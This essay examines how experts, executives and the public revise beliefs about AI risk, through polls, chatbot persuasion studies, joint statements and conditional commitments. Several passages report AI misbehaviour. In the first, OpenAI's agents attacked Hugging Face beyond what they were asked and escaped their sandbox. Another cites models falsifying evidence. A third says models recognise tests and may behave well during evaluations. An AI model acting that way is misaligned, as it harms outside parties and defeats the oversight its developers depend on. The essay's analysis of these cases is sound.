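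About 180 people attended, and 89 of them answered an anonymous poll both before and after. They were mostly members of the public, and only eight were faculty or academic researchers. As *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports, their average estimate that AI would cause extinction or similar disempowerment, if companies proceeded largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Most people, 61 percent, chose the same answer both times. How much people moved depended on how much they had already heard about the subject:

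| Prior familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

(The remaining person had heard nothing about it.)

Before the event, familiarity with the subject made no significant difference to people's estimates. Afterwards, people who knew less tended to be more worried than people who knew more. The simplest explanation is that newcomers were hearing the arguments for the first time, while the others had already taken them into account. The fall among experts means little because it comes from only two people.

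Newcomers' confidence in their estimates also rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole audience. That is a large increase after one hour with one advocate, even with a moderator raising objections.

The study had no control group, so it cannot show how much of the change the event caused. Of the 35 people who changed their answers, 29 raised them and six lowered them. The study calculates that this split is 3,734 times as likely under its best-fitting explanation as it would be if upward and downward moves were equally common. This makes chance a poor explanation, but it doesn't rule out other causes. Participants had just spent an hour with a speaker whose views were obvious, and some may have felt they ought to give a higher number. Others may have thought harder about the question the second time.

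A better design would invite more people than there were seats and fill the seats by lottery. If the people who missed out answered the same two polls and their average rose by 3 points, the event would account for only 3.4 of the 6.4 points. A third poll a month later would show whether the change had lasted.

Dropout may also have exaggerated the effect, because another 40 people answered only the first poll. If none of them would have changed their estimate, the average rise among everyone who took that poll would have been 4.4 points. Participants were also asked about their familiarity only after the event, when those Soares had just persuaded might have felt they had known very little beforehand. Soares and Kestin wrote the study, which is another reason for people with no part in the event to repeat it.

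### Arguing with a chatbot

Unlike a lecture, a language model can tailor an argument to one person's reasons. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) tested such arguments on 955 members of the public in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*. Each participant described either a conspiracy theory they believed or another belief that most experts would reject, such as a pseudoscientific claim. Participants rated their confidence from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging two rounds of messages with GPT-4o, which had instructions to argue against the belief with facts.

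Confidence in conspiracy theories fell by 10 points and confidence in the other beliefs by 5. These were relative falls of about 12 and 6 percent, so the average believer started at roughly 85 out of 100 and remained fairly sure. Telling participants that they were talking to an expert rather than an AI made no detectable difference, and neither did making the model sound more human. Boissin and colleagues conclude that the facts persuaded people, whoever seemed to be presenting them.

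Everyone in this study had a conversation that argued against their belief, so the comparison groups could test only the effects of the label and the tone. The study also excluded people whose initial confidence was below 50. Some of those who remained would have given an unusually high first answer and a lower second one even without a conversation, so the true effect may be smaller than the measured one. Three of the same researchers did find in 2024 that such conversations durably reduced conspiracy beliefs, but the newer study measured only the immediate effect.

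These results may not carry over to AI experts. The researchers chose beliefs that contradict an expert consensus, and the model could cite established facts that participants may never have seen. Experts have no consensus on whether AI will cause a catastrophe this century, and the events that would settle the question have not happened yet. Many specialists have also heard the other side's arguments. In the adversarial collaboration on AI risk, participants could list those arguments quite accurately and still barely changed their minds.

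Someone would also have to decide which belief the model should argue against. Boissin and colleagues could defend their choice because evidence had already discredited the claims they targeted. But someone could presumably instruct a model to talk Roman Yampolskiy out of his near-certainty of doom, or to talk Yann LeCun into worrying about it, and success with either would not show which of them had been wrong. Such conversations are more promising for correcting specific factual errors. For example, a model could show language researchers how few of their colleagues believe that scaling will solve nearly everything.

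### Joint research with an opponent

An adversarial collaboration can produce evidence that is new to both sides. Once the opponents have agreed on a fair test, they usually register its methods and predictions publicly before collecting data, so nobody can change the test after seeing the result. Many bring in a neutral arbiter to settle disputes, and some agree in advance to publish the results whatever they are.

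*Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 such projects, most of them in the behavioural sciences. About a third said beliefs had changed, but the largest group, 41 percent, gave a complicated answer, often saying that the disagreement had narrowed. One scholar said the studies had shown when their own intuition was right and when a collaborator's was. Another team discovered that one of its own analytical choices was part of the reason its results conflicted with the existing model.

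No participant said the results favoured their opponent's view, and five complained that their opponent had not changed their mind enough. Motivated reasoning could explain this, but scholars whose theories did well may also have been more willing to answer.

The survey probably makes the method look better than it is. The researchers contacted 87 people, and everyone who replied came from a project that had finished or nearly finished, so the results leave out people who gave up. The figures also rely on participants' memories, because nobody had recorded their beliefs at the start. Still, most reported little or no conflict and thought the work was better than their usual research, and 27 of the 29 would do it again, nine of them with conditions. It is useful for camps that distrust each other to know that some opponents can spend months on a study together without falling out.

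*AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, a more recent paper by Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, measured the change in belief among psychologists who disagreed about why people overestimate the share of minority faces in a display. One camp expected the error to grow when the faces belonged to a group that was also a minority where the viewer lived. Language models extracted the competing claims and proposed experiments, which the researchers refined and ran. The error did grow, and the two camps' confidence in the main hypotheses converged. The study did not include a collaboration without AI for comparison, so the models' contribution is unknown.

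The psychologists could vary the faces and measure the effect, but no one can test forecasts for 2100 by experiment. A joint study of AI would be more likely to change minds if it addressed a narrower question, such as the marginal risk of open weights. Supporters and opponents of release could first agree on what would count as dangerous help, and each write down how the result would change their view of publishing such models. They could then give some novices an open model and others only a search engine. The result would not settle the argument about superintelligence, but at least one side would probably have to revise its view on some point.

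### The same incident, read two ways

The sceptics in the forecasting study had little faith in theory and wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems. Some examples emerged in 2026. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and in September OpenAI disclosed six more cases of what it called "unexpected or concerning" behaviour, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings*.

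LeCun was unimpressed by the incidents, which he blamed on poor oversight and badly designed "sandboxes", the closed environments in which companies test models (Forlini, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, 2026). He considered them "totally preventable", since the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". Dario Amodei, by contrast, wrote that the agents in the July attack had behaved like "a fanatically devoted collective" and had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack (quoted in NDTV, *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO*, 2026). He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet.

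Each account is incomplete. The agents did not invent the goal of carrying out cyberattacks, since the test called for them, but nobody had told them to break into another company. LeCun's point that better engineering would have stopped them is reasonable for these agents. People still disagree, as they did before the incident, about whether it will hold for much more capable ones.

An incident should change someone's view only if it was more likely under one theory than under the other. Suppose two people both see a 1 percent chance that advanced AI will prove uncontrollable, and both think that in that case a break-in like this was 90 percent likely. The first thinks careless security made it 80 percent likely even if AI is controllable, and should move to about 1.1 percent. The second thinks it was only 10 percent likely if AI is controllable, and should move to about 8 percent. LeCun's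 explanation puts him close to the first person. To change his view much, a demonstration would have to show something he did not expect from a controllable system with poor security, such as an escape from a sandbox he had judged sound beforehand.

Jensen Huang did not change his mind either. He told CBS News that there was a "0% chance" of the world ending in 2030 and that the warnings were "not grounded in science". He was responding to Jacob Coxon's claim that AI developers fear extinction by the end of the decade, so his answer mostly concerns that timeline rather than the rest of the century. Huang also considered existing law on liability and unauthorised access sufficient. *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026) reports Huang's suspicion that the people calling for a slowdown have other motives, which would give him little reason to learn from their warnings.

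### What changed in September

Other executives did appear to change their minds. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that within nine hours on September 12, the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace of development. The change was mostly about policy. Amodei already considered the risks serious, but in the essay that started the endorsements, he wrote that he had become convinced "over the last few months" that investing in safety was not enough and that companies also had to slow their progress. *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) says that in 2023 he had seen little sense in slowing down, because models could not yet operate coherently as agents or do much damage through deception or hacking.

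Amodei changed his mind about a policy because the evidence had changed, while his basic theory stayed the same. According to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, his reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the July incident had shown agents doing things their developers did not intend.

The incident cannot explain everything, because some of the positions predate it. NDTV reports that Anthropic had already called for slowing or suspending development in early June, more than a month before the attack. Sam Altman first commented on slowing down in late July, after the attack, but his September position was partly a return to the one he had held in 2023. Demis Hassabis had proposed an industry standards body in July. Musk wrote only "Dario is right". Outlook India notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed Amodei's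 full plan, and that their companies kept investing heavily in more capable systems.

Separating beliefs about timing, risk and policy makes the public record easier to read:

| | Timing | Risk | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Saw progress speed up drastically from about summer 2026 | Already considered it serious | Changed from doubting a slowdown to demanding one |
| Altman | Expected gradual advances in mid-2025 | Signed the extinction statement in 2023 | Returned to supporting restraint |
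| Musk | No announced change | Has long put a bad outcome at 10 to 20% | Had asked for regulation before; now backs a slower pace |
| Patel | Changed from most of a decade to 2030 or sooner | Called an AI takeover "very plausible" in October | No announced change |
| LeCun | No announced change | Still rejects extinction warnings | Still thinks the warnings do harm |
| Huang | Rules out the end of the world in 2030 | Still rejects extinction warnings | Still wants no new rules |

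None of the six went from dismissing the danger to fearing it. The people who moved on policy had accepted the risk years earlier.

### Dwarkesh Patel's new forecast

The clearest change of belief was about timing, and it came from debate and evidence rather than an incident. Early in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a popular podcast about AI, thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. On November 13, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he announced that he now expected AI to equal the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. He credited debates, AI's rapid progress in mathematics, and evidence that AI was already speeding up AI research. METR, for example, had spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company's progress on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly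 because of AI.

Patel had argued for a year and a half that models lack basic learning abilities. In a follow-up conversation, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he stood by that view but had changed his mind about how much the weakness would slow AI research. New results alone would not have persuaded him. He still accepts that models have shown little ability to ask profound new questions in mathematics, but he came to think that AI research needs this less, because a laboratory mainly wants to know which of many possible changes makes a model better, and a computer can check that.

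Progress in mathematics changed Patel's timeline, but his concern about risk seems to rest on misbehaviour like that of OpenAI's agents. In an October interview quoted in Hot Air's *How Soon Will AI Dramatically Change the Economy?* (2026), he said that AIs would soon vastly outnumber and outthink people. He found a takeover very plausible if they were still as willing as current models to falsify evidence and attack institutions. The interview does not show whether he had been less worried before.

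Two weeks after the essay, Patel hosted Daniel Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil for what he thought would be a debate. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) says they agreed on much more than he had expected. Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not that AI would surpass every human expert before 2029 through an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, while Erdil put the chance at about 20 percent. They also disagreed about how well such AIs would treat people and how reassuring it is that current ones mostly seem nice. Nobody recorded their views beforehand, so the agreement may have existed before the discussion.

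### Why public changes of mind are weak evidence

We cannot tell from a handful of famous people how researchers in general respond to incidents. Journalists are more likely to report a dramatic reversal than a small adjustment, and executives have to consider investors, employees and governments when they speak. Several things happened within a few months, including the July attack, the mathematical results, Coxon's resignation and Anthropic's preparations for a stock market listing. Altman may have been responding to any of them, or to the embarrassment that his own company's agents had attacked another firm.

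Interviews would also not reveal small changes in belief. A sceptic whose estimate of extinction risk rose from 0.1 to 1 percent, as the median sceptic in the forecasting study expected after an alarming finding, could still tell a reporter that extinction was very unlikely. The Forecasting Research Institute's monthly expert panel could detect such a change by comparing forecasts from just before and after an incident. There would be no control group, because an incident affects everyone at once, but a sudden jump in one month would be hard to attribute to a slow trend.

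Policymakers' reactions in 2026 were just as mixed, and it is even harder to infer their forecasts from them. Representative Lori Trahan backed a federal safety bill because of the cyber skills of Anthropic's Mythos, while President Trump rejected the executives' appeal. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said OpenAI's management was responsible for the Hugging Face attack, which is close to LeCun's view. The New York Times reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson acknowledged that AI's risks were rising but did not want to pass rules hastily and give China an advantage.

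## Agreement on policy without agreement on risk

Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan backed the same federal AI bill for different reasons, and neither had to adopt the other's view of AI. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this kind of agreement "incompletely theorised". People accept the same rule, and perhaps a modest reason for it, without agreeing on the deeper principles that would justify it.

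In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, Sunstein (1994) gives the example of laws that protect endangered species, which people support for different reasons. One supporter feels a duty to nature, another wants stable ecosystems, and another hopes an obscure plant will yield a medicine. Judges constantly reach this kind of agreement, because they have many cases, little time and colleagues they must keep working with. Sunstein (1995) explains in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* that when judges disagree about an abstraction, they look for something more particular that they can accept.

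People can also agree on a broad principle and disagree about what it requires. Almost everyone thinks murder is wrong, but people disagree about abortion. Legislators often pass laws requiring regulation to be "feasible" or "reasonable" and leave officials to decide what those words mean. Such agreements are easier to reach, partly because they postpone the argument.

In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) proposed using Sunstein's idea to bring together researchers worried about AI's present harms and those worried about its long-term dangers. They thought it suited urgent problems that involve disputes nobody can resolve soon. They suggested that the two groups could work together on subjects including military AI, disinformation, surveillance and the publication of research that criminals could misuse.

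Their historical evidence is thin, because three selected cases cannot show that unity gave researchers influence. They contrast nanotechnology researchers, who may have lost influence through a public quarrel in 2003, with the scientists who set shared standards for genetic engineering in 1975 and those who helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences.

Stix and Maas also point out the weaknesses of such agreements. An agreement can break down without warning when circumstances change, because nobody has worked out how far it extends. A quick deal on one policy may end a conversation that would have led both sides to a better policy. A careless agreement may contain only a vague principle, such as that developers should act responsibly.

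Recent statements show how easily people who favour different policies can endorse the same broad goals. MIT Stone Center's *We Must Act Now* (2026) quotes a July appeal by hundreds of economists and technology leaders to build "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that steer AI towards benefiting society. Someone who wants to tax automation and someone who wants to subsidise retraining could both sign it. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) proposes two broad goals: that people keep meaningful agency as they live alongside AI, and that competing powers maintain stable relations. The camps could probably accept both goals and still disagree about how to reach them.

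### One rule, three reasons

People who worry about different risks from AI could all support a bill requiring AI companies to report serious incidents to a public agency within 15 days. Someone worried about extinction would want early warning of models that escape or deceive their makers. Someone worried about present harms would want a record of the people AI has already hurt, for example through bad medical advice or biased decisions. Someone worried about concentrated power would want to stop companies from hiding their failures.

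Supporters of incident reporting would start to disagree when they had to define an incident. Someone worried about extinction would want to include near misses that hurt nobody. Someone worried about present harms would want to include a wrongly refused loan, even though it threatens no catastrophe. Someone worried about concentrated power would care most about who can read the reports, since keeping them secret would give the government knowledge that the public lacks.

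California lawmakers settled these questions when they passed SB 53. The law focuses on catastrophic risk, so it offers little to someone worried about biased lending. Its reporting rules leave out some near misses, and the reports go to a state office that publishes only a summary. Each of the three people gets less than they wanted but may still prefer the law to having none.

A ban is harder to agree on:

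| Main worry | Incident reporting | Ban on superintelligence | Ban on open-weight frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Supports it as an early warning | Supports it, if it is enforceable | May support it, because nobody can recall the weights |
| Present harms | Supports it as a record of injuries | Sees little benefit if superintelligence is far off | Torn between preventing misuse and keeping outside scrutiny |
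| Concentrated power | Supports it as a check on companies | Wants to know who would enforce it | Opposes it, because a few companies would keep the best models |

Incident reporting imposes little burden and is useful under many forecasts of AI risk. A ban on superintelligence is far more burdensome, and most of its benefit depends on whether the disputed danger is real, so people with different forecasts will reach opposite answers from the same threshold formula. A ban on open weights fails to win agreement for a different reason. It would concentrate power, which is what some people fear most about AI, and no rewording of the ban would change that.

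A proposed ban can attract people with very different beliefs. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reports more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and politicians from the left and the right. But people who reject the extinction warnings had little reason to sign, and the statement did not require any country to change its laws.

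### Two rival forecasts and a joint statement

A more demanding attempt brought together people who had publicly argued against each other. In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group in Washington, held a two-day workshop on AI. Participants, including Sayash Kapoor and Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, tried to find strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher who also attended, then drafted a joint statement, which the *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* teams revised until it represented their views.

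The result was Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025), *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which Asterisk magazine published in November. It lists eleven points of agreement. Several concern policy:

- Developers should disclose their safety measures, and independent auditors should test models during and after training.
- Governments should protect whistleblowers and build the expertise to follow AI development.
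- Nobody should give current AI systems autonomous control of critical systems, such as nuclear weapons or data centres.
- Governments should watch for a company secretly using AI to improve AI very rapidly.

The authors also agreed that nobody has solved alignment and that spreading AI through the economy is generally good. Their agreement is much more specific than a vague call for responsibility, but it leaves out the measures that divide them most. They set no limit on what companies may build and did not say when a government should block a model.

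Their long-term forecasts still differed widely. The three *AI 2027* authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for "strong AGI", meaning AI at least as good as the best people at virtually everything people can do. Kapoor and Narayanan expected people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least the next 50 years. They thought methods of controlling AI could manage its effects even if alignment remained imperfect, whereas the *AI 2027* team expected those methods to fail against superhuman systems. In AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the team also rejected the idea that society should give speculative risks lower priority.

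The two teams agreed on many forecasts for the next few years as well as on policy. For instance, they all expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. AI's advances in mathematics during 2026 have already made that forecast doubtful. If the near future is less normal than both teams expected, they may agree on less.

The two sides had begun to recommend different policies by the following summer. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a July proposal by Daniel Kokotajlo, Larsen and four others to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, forcing more transparency and spreading power across more companies and countries. Narayanan and Kapoor warned in a 2026 essay against extraordinary government powers to restrict AI. Both positions are compatible with the joint statement because it did not include those powers.

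The statement is an agreement on paper, and it could not have led to SB 53, because Newsom signed that law, with its transparency rules and whistleblower protections, six weeks before the statement appeared. It may help legislators elsewhere defend similar measures, because opponents can no longer claim that only people who expect superintelligence soon support such measures.

### A shared account of the evidence

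Governments asked for the *International AI Safety Report* after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. It is meant to give policymakers a common account of what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how to manage them. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who takes the danger of extinction seriously. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), and over 30 countries and international organisations, including China and the European Union, nominated advisers.

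Many of the contributors disagree with each other elsewhere. Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Stephen Casper were all in the writing group, although Casper had criticised Bommasani's call for a high standard of evidence. The group also included Charlotte Stix, who had proposed incompletely theorised agreements for AI five years earlier. Geoffrey Hinton, Arvind Narayanan and Thomas Dietterich were senior advisers.

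Several rules make it easier for contributors to work together. The writers make no policy recommendations, and the national advisers give only technical feedback. The text carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any contributor or any government. A contributor can therefore help describe the evidence without endorsing every sentence or any policy that others might base on it. Bengio hopes for an international agreement on AI, but he told Transformer, in *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), that he held this view as a researcher and not as chair.

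Bengio and colleagues report that experts disagree about loss of control. Some find even human extinction plausible, while others think AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues divide the dispute into whether AI will become capable of undermining human control, whether it will tend to do so, and whether people will deploy it where it could cause great harm. This helps a legislator see which evidence bears on which question. But they do not say in this passage how many experts hold each view, so a reader cannot tell whether experts are evenly split or only a few dissent.

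The contributors also made agreement easier by narrowing the subject. The first edition, in 2025, had covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. The second left these out to concentrate on risks from the most capable models, although it kept chapters on jobs and human autonomy. People in AI ethics could reasonably object that this left their main concerns to another body. The UN's scientific panel on AI covers some of them. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists human rights, democracy and child safety among the panel's subjects. Bengio co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa.

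Agreement among experts has not guaranteed agreement among governments. The United States commented on drafts of the second *International AI Safety Report* but declined to back the final version. The report also goes out of date quickly. It used evidence published before December 2025 and concluded that AI systems did not yet have the abilities needed for loss of control. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July does not refute this, because people regained control, but a legislator relying on the report, published in February, would have missed important evidence. Nobody seems to have measured whether reading the report brings policymakers' views closer together.

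### "Pacing the Frontier"

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had carried out the attack on Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that automated AI research might advance faster than anyone could understand or control, and that competition stops any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

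According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the letter had 1,224 signatories by the next day. They included Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. But by one rough count, 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google's signed. The others may have disagreed, stayed silent for fear of their employers or never seen the letter, so it doesn't measure opinion across the industry.

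The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They also did not mention extinction, choose a method of pacing or say what would justify using it. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that their public comments contradict each other. A copy of these comments by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), *Pacing the Frontier*, shows how many different reasons people had for signing:

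- Leo Gao of OpenAI thought the world was in a "deadly race" and had to slow down to survive.
- Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think progress was dangerous yet but wanted the option of slowing it.
- Danny Sawyer of Google feared that pacing could do more harm than good, and signed because a planned attempt would be better than a panicked one.
- Luke Drago of Thinking Machines, an AI start-up, worried that a badly designed slowdown would put AI in a few hands.
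- Mathieu Lariviere of Meta listed present-day discrimination and privacy violations alongside catastrophic threats.

The letter is an incompletely theorised agreement among people who build AI, and its broad support depended on leaving the risks unspecified. Nate Soares complained that a reader could take "address emerging risks" to mean fixing today's security problems when a signatory meant preventing human extinction. Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was deliberately ambiguous, but thought this was right because a more explicit letter would have attracted fewer people. The ambiguity also caused confusion about whether the signatories wanted a slowdown now. CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reported that staff had urged the government to slow development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI,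 and Meta*, explained that they wanted tools to slow it if necessary.

The agreement will be harder to maintain if someone builds those tools. Gao would probably want to use them soon, Hadfield might wait, and Sawyer might decide that the proposed system was worse than none. By early December the companies had made voluntary promises in the White House Accord, but Congress had passed no law on pacing. Even the lead lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI relied on persuasion here. In their September letter on the New York State Assembly website, they called on the companies to coordinate among themselves.

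### Deciding in advance what would count

A conditional commitment is a promise to take a specific measure if specific evidence appears. For example, companies could promise to stop training a model if outside evaluators found that it could copy itself and avoid being shut down. People who are sceptical of existential risk and people who worry about it can both support such a commitment, because they can agree on what to do if the condition is met while disagreeing about whether it ever will be.

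Suppose a company promises to stop a project if it is found to be dangerous, and stopping would cost 100 units. A sceptic who thinks that finding has a 1 percent chance expects the promise to cost 1 unit. The sceptic can accept this much more easily than an immediate halt, which would cost the full 100 units for no apparent benefit. A worried colleague who puts the chance at 30 percent sees the promise as having a 30 percent chance of stopping a dangerous project.

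However, someone who signs such a promise may not want to keep it. After a finding like this, the median sceptic in the adversarial collaboration on AI risk would still have put the probability of catastrophe at only 1 percent. Someone with that estimate who thought a halt worthwhile only above 5 percent would consider the halt a mistake and look for a way out. A good trigger is therefore an event after which both sides would want the measure.

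Triggers are less suited to disputes over values. Test results will not change the mind of someone who thinks companies have no right to gamble with other people's lives, or of someone who treats the freedom to share software as sacred. Both may resent a trigger as an attempt to bargain over a principle, and respond better to a symbolic concession. The Future of Life Institute's proposed ban includes conditions for lifting it but has a similar difficulty. Researchers disagree so widely that the required "broad scientific consensus" might never arrive, so a sceptic could reasonably see the ban as permanent.

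The general idea of conditional commitments has long had broad support. *Coordinated Pausing*, an early proposal for companies to stop together when tests reveal dangerous abilities, cites a survey of 51 experts. Ninety-eight percent agreed that developers of AGI should test for such abilities, and 93 percent thought they should pause if they found "sufficiently dangerous" ones. But the experts could agree on that without agreeing on which abilities were sufficiently dangerous. Bengio and colleagues find it difficult to say when a model is likely enough to undermine human control to justify compulsory measures. They also report that models increasingly recognise tests, so a model might behave well enough during an evaluation to avoid triggering a commitment.

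The July attack raised the question of who decides when an AI company should pause. Nolan reports that several outside experts thought the attack might have reached the "critical" level in OpenAI's safety policy, at which the company had pledged to pause development until it had better controls. OpenAI did not confirm this, but Sam Altman said the incident had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The company took a step similar to the one it had pledged without confirming that the attack had reached the critical level, which leaves outsiders unsure what would trigger another pause.

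Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and most such commitments are voluntary. SB 53 makes any trigger for action in a large developer's published framework legally binding, but a company can avoid the duty by writing a weaker framework.

### Assemblies and AI mediators

Deliberative assemblies bring together ordinary people, usually chosen at random, to study a question, hear from experts and discuss it in small groups. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes one of the best-measured examples, a 2019 event where more than 500 American voters spent a long weekend discussing five national issues, which did not include AI. The organisers compared them with a control group. Republicans and Democrats moved closer on many of the policies that had divided them most, and their warmth towards each other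 rose by more than 10 points on a scale of 0 to 100.

Software can do some of a human mediator's work. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine. Members of a small group each write their opinion on a question. A language model drafts several statements that might express what they have in common, and another model predicts how each person would rank them. The group sees the most promising statement, criticises it and receives a revised version.

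The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and agreement within groups rose by about 8 percentage points after the discussion, roughly equivalent to four people in every hundred changing sides on an evenly split question. The effect is modest but useful for a short exchange between strangers. The experiments measured agreement with a position, and none of the groups had to write a law or live with its consequences.

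Neither of these trials was meant to settle a dispute between AI researchers or policymakers. A later AI-assisted collaboration by Mellers and colleagues involved experts, but they were psychologists. The CSET workshop involved AI researchers, but it used no AI mediator and nobody measured their views before and after.

A mediator might also work less well for experts, who would probably notice if a statement won support by being vague. Many would distrust a system built by one of the companies whose regulation they were discussing. In a useful trial, researchers and legislative staff would try to agree on a specific text, such as the definition of a reportable incident, with either a human or an AI mediator. The organisers could check a month later whether the participants still supported the text and whether any legislator had put it into a bill.
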